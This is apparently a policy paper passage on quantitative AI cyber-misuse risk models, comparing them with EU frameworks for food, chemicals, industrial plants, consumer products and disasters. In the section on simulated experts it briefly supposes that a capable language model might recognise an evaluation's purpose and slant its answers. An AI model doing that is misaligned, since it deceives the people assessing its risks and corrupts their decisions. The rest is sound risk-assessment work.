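At the low end, AI appears to reduce harm by €18 million a year. The break-even point is a success rate of about 1.3%, so it is uncertain whether AI increases or reduces harm. AI could lower the success rate, for instance, by attracting unskilled groups that attack more often and fail more often.

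However, this comparison assumes that the baseline is known exactly. The experts may mainly be unsure how well hospitals defend themselves, which would affect attacks both with and without AI. If the success rate with AI is 1%, the baseline might be 0.8%, and AI would raise harm from €32 million to €62 million. If the rate with AI is 5%, the baseline might be 4%, and AI would raise harm from €160 million to €312 million. Because AI nearly doubles the harm in either case, the provider could be fairly sure that AI makes things worse while being very unsure of the total. A risk model therefore needs to record how large each uncertainty is and whether the baseline and the AI estimate share it.

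### Nine risk models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six steps to nine kinds of attack, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. They divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, from reconnaissance to the final damage.

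The risk estimates draw on two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither directly tests a model's ability to deceive people, although several of the attacks depend on it. The phishing estimates therefore rely on guesses about how well a model can write phishing emails, based on its skill with code.

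The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That model alone required about 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. To estimate the uplift in the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

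For seven of the nine attacks, expected yearly harm was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. It was significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases. Murray and colleagues compared the factors on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, so each factor can be given a share of the increase. In the hospital example, extra groups would account for about two-fifths of the increase, higher success for a third, and extra attacks per group for the rest. The shares differed widely across the nine cyber models, but attacks per group never had the largest share.

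Expected harm fell in the other two cases, espionage by the most capable state hackers and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead and hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of its high values and lowered the average. So at least part of the fall probably comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

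The ransomware model for smaller firms is the only one where human and simulated experts can be compared. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human estimates were also very lopsided, with a few extreme values pulling the mean above the middle half of the results.

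If the language model's estimates were also too low elsewhere, the other eight results understate the risk. The human estimates are not a reliable benchmark either, since one person gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

Two assumptions raise the estimates: attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model, and defenders do not improve their defences in response. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could include the probability that attackers get past the safeguards. In the hospital example, a 50% chance that the safeguards hold completely would cut expected harm from €156 million to €118 million, halfway back to the baseline.

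The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could identify the specific figures they dispute, which is hard to do with a phrase like "significant uplift". The results for "current" AI describe AI models that are now more than a year old.

### Has the risk crossed a threshold?

The second method starts from the decision. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the cyber thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks and finds most too vague to apply consistently. Many use words such as "meaningful" or "material" without defining them, and treat an AI model as safe until it passes a fixed point. A few contain numbers, such as the AI developer Magic's, which refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks.

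Jackson and colleagues propose replacing such cut-offs with probabilities from a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as whether an AI model can write expert-quality attack tools, and each arrow shows that one node influences another. A node without incoming arrows has a starting probability, called a prior. Every other node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The final node represents the level of risk, with states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable".

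A very small invented network shows how it works. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can write expert-quality attack tools. If it can, the chance that the risk is intolerable is 30%. If it can't, the chance is 3%. The probability of intolerable risk is then:

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.084, or 8.4%

Testers now try to make the AI model write such a tool, and they succeed. Suppose a test like this succeeds 80% of the time when the ability is there and 10% of the time when it isn't, perhaps because a weak AI model got lucky. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the AI model has the ability:

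(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3

The probability of intolerable risk rises to 21%. If the provider had decided in advance to pause a release at 15%, this test alone would trigger the pause.

A provider can also run the network backwards from an intolerable risk to find its most likely causes. It can change one input at a time to see which matters most, or add a node for a defence to see how far the risk falls. A node can combine expert opinion with data. If the provider counts an expert's estimate of 20% as equal to ten observations, and six of ten attempts in a real trial then succeed, the combined estimate is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

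Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, but they offer a proposal, not a finished network. Building one would be laborious. For example, a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs values for 1,024 combinations unless the builders simplify. The standard form also can't contain loops, even though attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. The network also can't be used to determine how much risk is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues call this a societal question, so the 15% in the example would have to be set outside the network.

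The two methods overlap, since Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks. But they simplify the networks so much that these are mainly useful for calculating total harm. The simplified networks cannot, for instance, show how success at one step of an attack changes the odds of success at another. A provider could use scenarios to estimate expected harm, and a fuller network to track how new evidence changes the chance of crossing a limit.

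### Why the numbers may be wrong

Developers of both methods helped write the workshop paper, which was published in September 2026. As developers, they want this kind of modelling to succeed, but they are frank about its problems.

Most current risk models treat their factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose a new AI model is equally likely to be weak or strong at hacking, and an attack has two steps, each of which succeeds 10% of the time with a weak model and 50% of the time with a strong one. Each step succeeds 30% of the time on average, and multiplying these averages gives a 9% chance that both succeed. But both steps use the same AI model, so the chance is 1% if the model is weak and 25% if it is strong, which averages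 to 13%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk by almost a third.

The method of Murray and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the experts estimate every step for a stated level of ability. It still misses other links between factors. For example, a higher success rate would probably attract more criminal groups, but the method does not adjust the number of groups to reflect this. Including every link is impractical because five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and each pair needs an estimate that may be little more than a guess.

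The models also leave out many scenarios. Nine cyber scenarios cover a small part of what attackers could do, and there is no history of loss of control from which to draw up a list. The workshop concluded that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk. That is true only if they don't overestimate the risk from the scenarios they include. The cyber models could overestimate it, because they leave out safeguards by assuming unrestricted access and passive defenders. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from missing attacks. Workshop participants also doubted that more detailed models would help while data are so poor, because detail can make a guess look precise.

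Validation is the hardest problem because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The workshop paper suggests other checks, such as testing whether small changes in the inputs overturn the result, or whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts provide the estimates. These checks can expose a fragile risk model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

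Risk models can be tested better on less extreme events. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before controlled studies that compare attackers with and without AI. One of their ransomware models also predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, the number of double extortion attacks (which both encrypt and steal data) per criminal group will rise substantially. They expect security companies to be able to detect such a large rise, so its absence would count against the risk model. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI models, criminals and defences all change at the same time. It is also becoming harder to find out what attacks without AI would look like, because criminals are building AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't see.

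Simulated experts are inexpensive, and few people know both AI and hacking well enough to replace them. But Jackson and colleagues note that the method relies on the same kind of system whose danger it is supposed to measure. A more capable language model might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Policymakers may also be reluctant to accept a language model's opinion even when it forecasts well. So far, simulated experts seem good enough to fill in rough values, but the gap in the ransomware estimates is a strong reason not to rely on them for a close decision.

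### Ranking defences and setting limits

Supporters of these methods reply that a risk model can be useful even when its totals are unreliable. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that established industries usually use risk models to inform trade-offs between risks, costs and benefits. Many such choices only require knowing which option is better. The workshop paper argues that two risk models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the same defences in the same order.

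The hospital example supports this. Suppose better backups would halve the success rate, while more arrests would remove a fifth of the groups. At a success rate of 1%, backups would save €31 million a year and arrests €12 million. At 5%, backups would save €156 million and arrests €62 million. Backups save more in both cases, even though the total is five times higher in the second.

The ranking is only as reliable as the estimates of what each defence does. If backups halve the success rate in theory but most hospitals never test them, arrests might rank first. The ranking also does not show whether a defence is worth its price. Backups that cost €40 million a year would be a good investment at a 5% success rate but a bad one at 1%.

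Ranking different attacks is less reliable than ranking defences against one attack. Murray and colleagues think their cyber results can help set priorities, but the simulated experts' errors may differ between attacks, as the odd result for espionage suggests, and this could change the ranking.

The reply also leaves out the most important decision under the Code, which is whether a model's risks are acceptable. If a provider set its limit for the hospital scenario at €100 million a year, the low estimate of €62 million would fall within the limit, but the best guess of €156 million would exceed it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing thresholds may require cautious assumptions and upper estimates. The provider would then judge its model by the upper estimate of €312 million, and would still have to allow for attacks that nobody has modelled.

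## What do established EU risk frameworks demand of a risk assessment?

EU law dealt with acceptable risk long before the AI Act. Food scientists, chemical companies, plant operators, market inspectors and disaster planners all assess risk under older rules, often with incomplete data. Those rules can be compared on five questions: who carries out the assessment, what unit it uses for risk, how it handles uncertainty, who decides what risk is acceptable, and what happens when data are missing.

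### Precaution starts with evidence

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment, and they do not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission intends to use the principle, and aims in part to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism. The Commission also applies the principle to human, animal and plant health. Before the principle applies, someone must identify a potentially dangerous effect, and scientists must evaluate the available data and find that they cannot determine the risk with enough certainty.

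The evaluation should attempt four steps. For a chemical residue in milk, scientists would ask what illness it can cause (hazard identification), how much of it causes illness (hazard characterisation), how much of it people drink (exposure assessment), and therefore how likely and how serious illness is (risk characterisation). If they cannot complete all four steps, the Commission expects them to describe what they don't know and which assumptions they used in place of data.

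The Commission also distinguishes the caution of scientists from that of decision-makers. Scientists are cautious within the assessment when they set a safe dose well below the lowest harmful one, whereas officials apply the precautionary principle when they ban a product because the assessment is inconclusive. Officials need to know the scientists' margins, or they may unknowingly add their own and produce a total margin that nobody decided on. For example, if a toxicologist divides a dose by 100 and an official then divides the result by 10, the total margin is 1,000.

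The Commission considers the decision whether to act "eminently political". Authorities can legitimately choose to do nothing, fund research or warn the public. Any measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with measures in similar fields, and must take costs and benefits into account. Authorities must revise it as the science develops, so a precautionary ban has no fixed end date but should not outlast the uncertainty that justified it. The lack of a proven cause or a numerical probability does not justify inaction. Decision-makers should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

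Two years later, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) largely endorsed these principles in *Pfizer*, case T-13/99. Farmers had long put small doses of antibiotics in animal feed to speed up growth. In December 1998, the Council of the EU banned four of these additives, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared, though nobody had proved it, that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to people, which would make related medicines useless.

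The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised against a ban. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) reports that the committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the government had already banned virginiamycin, and said that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Pfizer argued that the Council had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and decided on political grounds, according to the Court's press release in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

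The Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer. It held that an authority does not need conclusive evidence before it acts, but cannot rely on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". In a parallel judgment the same day, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court held that the scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they don't fully demonstrate it. Zero risk cannot be the standard, because nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm.

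The Council could also depart from its committee's advice. The committee's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate to decide how much risk society should accept. But an institution that rejects expert advice must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The Council relied on parts of the committee's own analysis and on a newer study of live rats, which gave further evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The committee had dismissed that study in one sentence, without giving reasons.

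The Court went further in *Alpharma*, where nobody had asked the committee for an opinion on bacitracin zinc, the additive at issue. It accepted that the institutions could reason from opinions on the other antibiotics and from reports by international bodies, but only in exceptional circumstances. It also held that the institutions must set the level of risk above which they will act, which it called a critical probability threshold. They had no probability to compare with such a threshold because the figures on transfer didn't exist.

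Both judgments limit what a public authority may do to a company, and the Court reviewed the Council's decisions only for manifest errors and misuse of power. The judgments do not set a standard for a company's own risk assessment, so an AI provider could not cite *Pfizer* as a reason to leave unproven scenarios out of its risk model. The case would be more useful to a provider whose AI model the Commission had restricted on speculative grounds.

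### Food: scientists assess, officials decide

The General Food Law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), made the division between science and politics institutional. It defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of an adverse health effect resulting from a hazard, which is close to the AI Act's definition. It defines risk assessment as the four scientific steps above, and risk management as a "distinct" process of weighing policy options.

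The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks at EU level. Article 6 of the General Food Law, Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, requires assessors to use the available scientific evidence and to work independently, objectively and transparently. The Commission and the member states then decide how to manage the risk. They must consider EFSA's opinion and may also consider other legitimate factors, such as whether inspectors could enforce a limit or whether a ban would end a traditional way of making cheese.

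Suppose a company wants approval for a new sweetener (all figures are invented). Rats show no ill effects at 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Assessors divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others:

500 / (10 × 10) = 5 mg per kilogram a day

A 60-kilogram adult could therefore safely consume 300 mg a day. If a can of soft drink contains 80 mg, an adult who drinks three cans is within the limit, but one who drinks five consumes 400 mg and exceeds it by a third. A 20-kilogram child, whose limit is 100 mg, would exceed it with two cans. EFSA would report these results, and the Commission and the member states would decide how to respond. They could refuse approval or cap the sweetener at 60 mg a can. With the cap, the adult who drinks five cans would consume 300 mg and stay within the limit,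 but the child would still exceed theirs with two.

This calculation contains no probability, even though the legal definition of risk mentions one. The assessors compare a dose with a limit and use the two factors of 10 to account for uncertainty. Heavy drinkers who exceed the limit by a third have used up part of a safety margin whose true size nobody knows, which does not mean that a third of them will fall ill. Food assessors do estimate probabilities in other cases, such as when they assess how many people a contaminated batch of meat might infect, and EFSA has separate guidance on obtaining such estimates from experts.

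Assessors do not set an acceptable daily intake for chemicals that damage DNA or cause cancer, because there may be no dose without risk. For certain contaminants that producers cannot avoid completely, the Commission describes a different rule, to keep the level as low as reasonably achievable.

The effect of missing data depends on whether a product needs approval before it can be sold. A sweetener does, so a company without adequate data cannot sell it. Most ordinary foods need no approval. If an assessment of the available information points to possible harm but leaves scientific uncertainty, Article 7 of the General Food Law allows authorities to take provisional measures while scientists gather more evidence. Authorities must keep these measures proportionate and review them within a reasonable time.

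For products that need approval, EFSA relies heavily on studies that applicants pay for. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA when they commission studies to support an application, so EFSA can ask what happened to any study they started but did not submit. If EFSA and another EU body or a national agency disagree on a substantive scientific point, they must by law try to resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it.

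### Chemicals: the manufacturer compares exposure with a safe level

REACH gives most of the work to companies. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), manufacturers, importers and industrial users must ensure that the substances they make, sell or use do not adversely affect health or the environment. Article 5 is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it before selling it, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure, much as training compute is for capability in the AI Act.

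REACH reversed the usual burden of proof for most industrial chemicals. Since its registration duties began to apply in June 2008, companies have had to produce the evidence about their chemicals' safety. In EUR-Lex's summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers must still demonstrate a danger in most cases, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. That was accurate when the Commission published its communication in 2000, before REACH.

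From 10 tonnes a year, the company normally has to carry out a chemical safety assessment. The annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) requires it first to examine dangers to human health, physical dangers such as explosion, dangers to the environment, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. If the substance is hazardous, the company must then estimate exposure and characterise the risk. reachonline.eu's *Annex I* reproduces an early version of the method. Lawmakers have since updated the classification rules it refers to, but the central comparison of exposure with hazard is the same.

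That comparison uses the derived no-effect level (DNEL), the exposure above which people should not go. Take a cleaning solvent, again with invented numbers. Animals show no effects at 500 mg per cubic metre of air, and the manufacturer divides this by 25 to allow for differences between species and between people. The DNEL is then 20 mg. Workers who use the solvent in a closed room breathe air with 40 mg, and with an extractor fan they breathe air with 10 mg:

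without a fan: 40 / 20 = 2

with a fan: 10 / 20 = 0.5

A ratio above 1 means that the manufacturer has not shown adequate control of the risk. The ratio is not a probability, so 0.5 does not mean that half the workers will become ill. For explosions and fires, where a safe dose makes little sense, the manufacturer must instead show that the likelihood and severity of an accident are negligible.

The exposure estimate must reflect real conditions. The European Parliament and Council's 2008 text requires the manufacturer to consider representative measurements, the quantity for each use, major impurities, and how exposure varies by place and time. The estimate must also cover every relevant route of exposure, since a worker may absorb the solvent through the skin as well as inhale it.

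Under REACH, if several studies examine the same effect, the manufacturer should normally use the one that gives the most cause for concern, and it must justify any other choice. If one study of the solvent found no effects at 500 mg but another found effects from 100 mg upward, the DNEL would fall from 20 mg to 4 mg. Even with the fan, the ratio would then be 2.5, and the company would need either better controls or a good reason to reject the second study. The rule makes it harder to choose the most convenient result, but it can also give a poor study too much influence.

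The manufacturer must state where it has no data. If it needs any of the more demanding animal tests, it proposes them to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and, while it waits, records the interim precautions it takes and recommends to customers. If it cannot derive a safe level, as with many substances that cause cancer or genetic mutations, it must say so and explain why.

For chemicals that persist in the environment, accumulate in living things and are toxic, REACH does not use the usual comparison of exposure and effects, because neither can be estimated reliably over the long term. The company must instead work out where the chemical could escape and minimise emissions throughout the chemical's life. It cannot use a low risk estimate from a model to argue that the risk is acceptable.

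The manufacturer then passes the results down the supply chain as exposure scenarios, attached to the safety data sheet that customers receive. An exposure scenario in REACH is a set of conditions for safe use, unlike a risk scenario, which describes how harm could happen. The solvent's exposure scenario might specify an extractor fan, gloves and a maximum of four hours' use a day. A garage that uses the solvent without a fan generally has to change its practice or carry out its own assessment. If the garage finds that the recommended gloves dissolve, it has to tell its supplier, who may have to correct the assessment.

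Companies therefore make the first decision about acceptability, and public authorities can override it. ECHA checks some registrations. The Commission can restrict a substance across the EU after one ECHA committee has given an opinion on the risk and another on the economic and social effects. For certain substances of very high concern, companies need the Commission's permission for each use. The Commission can grant permission even if a company can't show that the risk is adequately controlled, provided the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

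### Industrial plants: one directive, several national limits

The Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. It covers sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. For chlorine, the basic duties start at 10 tonnes and stricter ones at 25 tonnes.

Operators of the sites with stricter duties must submit a safety report to the national authority. The report describes possible major accidents, what could trigger them, and how far and how severely they would affect people and the environment. Triggers include operating errors, floods, earthquakes and accidents at neighbouring sites. The operator must also review past accidents involving the same substances and processes.

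Seveso comes closest to the scenario-based risk modelling in the Code of Practice, but it does not always require a probability. The operator may describe either the probability of an accident or the conditions under which it would occur. Some countries use fault trees and event trees, while others choose a reference accident, such as a broken pipe, and calculate how far the toxic cloud would spread. If the cloud would be dangerous up to 800 metres away, planners keep new homes at least that far from the plant, no matter how rarely such pipes break.

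The directive also leaves the limit of acceptable risk to the member states, which have chosen very different ones:

- The Netherlands sets a limit of one in a million a year for homes and other vulnerable buildings. The figure is the chance that an accident would kill a person who stayed at that spot, unprotected, all year.
- Flanders, in Belgium, uses one in 100,000 at the edge of the site, one in a million for residential areas, and one in 10 million for places such as schools and hospitals.
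- France places each possible accident on a grid with five classes of probability and five of severity, which depend on how many people the accident could affect.
- Germany mainly uses separation distances based on the consequences of standard accidents and sets no numerical limit on the probability of death.

If a plant creates a one in 2 million yearly risk of death at a nearby hospital, that risk is within the Dutch limit but five times the Flemish limit. A German planner would ask how far the hospital is from the plant and would not need the risk figure.

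Limits can also treat one large accident as worse than several small ones. Dutch authorities traditionally used a guide value of one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, and one in 10 million for those that kill at least 100. An accident with ten times as many deaths therefore had to be a hundred times rarer. If the limit were based on expected deaths, like the yearly totals in the hospital ransomware example, the larger accident would only have to be ten times rarer.

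The national authority examines the safety report and tells the operator its conclusions. It must prohibit a site from operating if the measures to prevent or limit major accidents are seriously deficient. The operator has to show that it has taken all necessary measures. If the report is incomplete, the authority can demand more information. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new technical knowledge justifies it.

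### Consumer products: one table for every country

For consumer products, the EU does have a common numerical scale. National authorities use Safety Gate, a rapid alert system, to warn each other about dangerous products. To help them rate risks consistently, the Commission included a table in its 2019 guidelines, Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417. A 2024 delegated regulation sets criteria for assessing risk under the newer General Product Safety Regulation, but the 2019 table remains the clearest example of an EU-wide scale.

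An assessor describes the steps by which a product could injure someone, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the probabilities. The assessor then rates the severity of the injury on four levels. Level 1 injuries need no more than first aid, and level 2 injuries may need a visit to an emergency department. Level 3 injuries normally involve a hospital stay and effects that last more than six months. Level 4 covers deaths and severe permanent disability.

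| Probability of injury over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
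| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| More than 1 in 1 million | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Consider a stepladder with a weak catch. Suppose the catch fails on one ladder in 100, somebody is standing near the top in one failure out of 10, and one such fall in 20 breaks a hip, a level 3 injury. The probability is:

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/20,000

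The risk is medium. The guidelines then recommend a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain estimates to see whether the rating changes. If the catch fails on one ladder in 10, the probability rises to 1 in 2,000 and the risk becomes high. If, in addition, one fall in five breaks a hip, the probability rises to 1 in 500 and the risk becomes serious, which calls for rapid action by the authorities. Because the rating depends on these estimates, the authority would do better to test some catches than to debate the table.

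The table rates the risk from a single product, regardless of how many are sold. If each ladder has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a broken hip, 1,000 ladders would probably cause none and a million would cause about 50, but the rating would be the same. An authority can consider sales when it decides what to do, but the rating itself would leave out much of the danger from a product that is risky mainly because it reaches many people.

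### Disasters: likelihood and impact on a grid

Governments assess the broadest range of risks. Decision No 1313/2013/EU on the Union Civil Protection Mechanism requires member states to assess the risk of disasters such as floods, pandemics and industrial accidents, and to send the Commission a summary every three years. The Commission's 2010 guidelines on risk assessment and mapping recommend a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact.

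The guidelines divide impact into categories because no single unit covers them all. Governments count people who die, suffer serious injury or illness, or permanently lose their homes. They measure economic and environmental damage in euros, and score political and social effects, such as public disorder, from 1 (limited) to 5 (catastrophic). The guidelines suggest separate grids for different kinds of impact, so that governments don't have to convert them into a common unit.

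They also suggest that a national assessment include disasters that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year and could affect more than 50 people, cause more than €100 million of damage, or have significant political effects. Governments should also consider rarer disasters if the losses could exceed 0.6% of gross national income.

Suppose a country with a national income of €500 billion faces two dangers. A flood has a 2% chance each year of causing €300 million of damage, and a dam failure has a 0.01% chance of causing €60 billion. The dam failure's probability is far below the 1% cut-off, but the country should still consider it because the damage would far exceed €3 billion (0.6% of its income). Both dangers have an expected loss of €6 million a year, but they appear at different points on the grid and need different preparations.

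The guidelines do not set numerical limits for the grid's five levels, so "likely" may mean different things in different countries. Governments can use expert opinion where records are poor, and they can describe uncertainty by assessing a disaster at several intensities. The EU sets no maximum acceptable risk, and each government decides which risks to reduce and which to accept.

### A shared sequence without a shared scale

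| | Food | Chemicals (REACH) | Industrial plants (Seveso III) | Consumer products (Safety Gate) | Disasters (civil protection) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | EFSA, partly with data from companies | Manufacturer or importer | Plant operator | National authority | National government |
| Unit of risk | Usually a dose compared with a safe intake | Exposure divided by a safe level | Probability of death a year, a grid, or a distance, depending on the country | Probability of injury over the product's lifetime, with four severity levels | Likelihood and impact on a five-level grid |
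| How is uncertainty handled? | Safety factors, stated uncertainties | Safety factors, study of highest concern | National methods | Sensitivity analysis | Several intensities |
| Who decides what is acceptable? | Commission and member states | Company first; Commission for restrictions and authorisations | National or regional authorities | National authority, using the EU table | National government |
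| What if data are missing? | No approval, or provisional measures | No registration; interim controls during tests | Authority requests more information and can prohibit operation | Further tests, or a cautious estimate | Expert opinion |

The EU's established risk frameworks follow roughly the same steps, although the EU has no single method for assessing risk. The steps are to identify what could cause harm, work out how it would reach people, estimate how serious the harm would be and often how likely it is, and then decide what to do. The frameworks use different scales, and the same number can lead to very different conclusions.

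Established risk frameworks in the EU would treat a 3 in 100,000 chance of death differently. If a toaster posed that risk over its lifetime, it would count as high in the Safety Gate table, one step below serious. For someone living near a Dutch chemical plant, the same chance each year would be 30 times the legal limit. If 3 in 100,000 were instead the yearly probability of a national disaster, the government would leave the disaster out of its assessment unless the damage could be enormous. The figure would have no obvious place in the dose comparisons for a sweetener or a solvent, and a bank's risk model measures financial losses instead of deaths.

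Some of this variation is reasonable, because people choose to buy a toaster and can return it, while the neighbours of a chemical plant may get nothing in exchange for the risk. Other variation is harder to defend, such as a tenfold difference between the limits for a hospital on either side of the Dutch-Belgian border. The Commission's communication requires consistent protective measures in similar circumstances, but it does not require authorities to measure risk in the same way. An AI provider that borrows a limit from one of these frameworks therefore also has to adopt the framework's unit, time period and view of who bears the risk, or explain why the limit still makes sense without them.

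## What would make an AI risk model consistent with established EU practice?

A realistic aim is for an official who works on food, chemicals or industrial plants to be able to read a provider's risk model, find the quantities they need, and see why they might reach a different decision from the provider's. No EU law requires the model to follow the methods used in those fields, and it couldn't follow them all because they differ.

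That aim has six parts, and each one suggests a test.

| Part | Test | Status for a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Does "risk" cover both the probability and the severity of harm? Can readers tell which law's "systemic risk" the document means? | The AI Act sets the definitions |
| Harms counted | Does the analysis cover public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole? | The AI Act requires it |
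| Unit and time period | Can a reader work out how many people suffer harm, out of how many, and over what period? | Good practice only |
| Uncertainty | Does each estimate have a range, and does the provider explain where the range comes from? | The Code requires a safety margin and stated assumptions, but no particular method |
| Acceptance rule | Did the provider set its limit before it saw the results? | The Code requires risk tiers, but the provider chooses the level |
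| Traceable evidence | Can an outsider follow each number back to a test, a record or a stated assumption? | The Code requires a report of evidence and assumptions; tracing every number is good practice |

The Code binds only its signatories. The unit of risk has the least support in law. A signatory may report a verbal score such as "moderate", which an official can't convert into the deaths per year they need.

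### Shared words with different meanings

Vocabulary is the easiest part to make consistent, because the AI Act's definition of risk is already common in product safety. *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), a draft standard from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, uses the same definition. It also distinguishes the steps between an AI system and an injury.

The draft places a "hazardous situation" between the risk scenario and the harm. In the invented hospital example, this situation begins when doctors have to treat patients without their records. The draft also includes the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm in the probability of harm, so the provider would also have to consider whether ambulances could take patients elsewhere.

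"State of the art" is a less safe term to borrow because the draft and the Code use it differently. In the draft, it means what people generally accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. In the Code, it means something beyond best practice. A fault tree based on six experts' estimates might therefore be state of the art for a hiring tool under the draft, but not for the AI model inside it under the Code. Article 8 of the AI Act refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art for high-risk systems, so both meanings will probably remain in use.

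The draft also covers fewer harms than a model provider must consider. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can lead to injury, ill health or interference with fundamental rights. If an attack stopped a hospital from sending bills for a week, the lost income alone would probably not count. Systemic risk under the AI Act also covers public security and society as a whole, so a model provider that copied the draft's list of harms could leave out losses that matter under Article 55.

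### One estimate on several scales

With AI, the hospital example produced 0.39 expected deaths a year across the EU. Dividing this by the EU's roughly 450 million residents gives an individual risk:

0.39 / 450,000,000 ≈ 9 in ten billion per person a year

If the AI model has 100 million users, which is another invented figure, the result per user is:

0.39 / 100,000,000 ≈ 4 in a billion per user a year

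The yearly chance of at least one death is nevertheless about 32%, compared with 18% at the baseline.

The risk would be low on the Safety Gate scale for consumer products, where a fatal risk counts as low if its probability is below 1 in a million over the product's lifetime. One person's use of the AI model for ten years would have about a 4 in 100 million chance of causing a death, and reaching the limit would take more than 250 years of use. The risk would look different on a civil protection scale. The EU guidelines don't define "likely", but most planners would use the word for something that happens about one year in three.

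Each rating suits its purpose. The product scale helps authorities decide whether a particular ladder or toaster is too dangerous to sell, so the number of owners does not affect the rating. Emergency planners need to know how often they will have to respond, so dividing deaths by the number of users would not help them.

The civil protection grid measures impact as well as likelihood, so a likely event is not necessarily a serious one. One death is far below the guidelines' threshold of 50 people affected. A single attack costs €4 million, well below the €100 million threshold, but the yearly total of €156 million exceeds it. The planner therefore has to decide whether to count the 39 attacks as one disaster or 39 small ones. If one group hit all the hospitals in the same weekend, the attacks would count as one disaster for most purposes.

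Another problem with the figure per user is that the victims are patients, and most users will never go near the affected hospitals. The figure is more like pedestrian deaths per driver than the risk a faulty toaster poses to its user. The risk is much more concentrated among patients. Suppose an attacked hospital has 500 emergency patients in the week of the attack. One successful attack in 100 causes a death, so each patient's risk is 1 in 50,000, about 23,000 times the yearly average for an EU resident.

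AI also accounts for only part of the total. Without it, there would still be 0.20 expected deaths a year, so AI adds 0.19.

| Measure | Total with AI | Added by AI | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 0.39 | 0.19 | A regulator comparing costs and benefits |
| Yearly chance of at least one death | 32% | 14 percentage points | An emergency planner |
| Deaths per EU resident a year | 9 in ten billion | 4 in ten billion | An authority comparing risks to the public |
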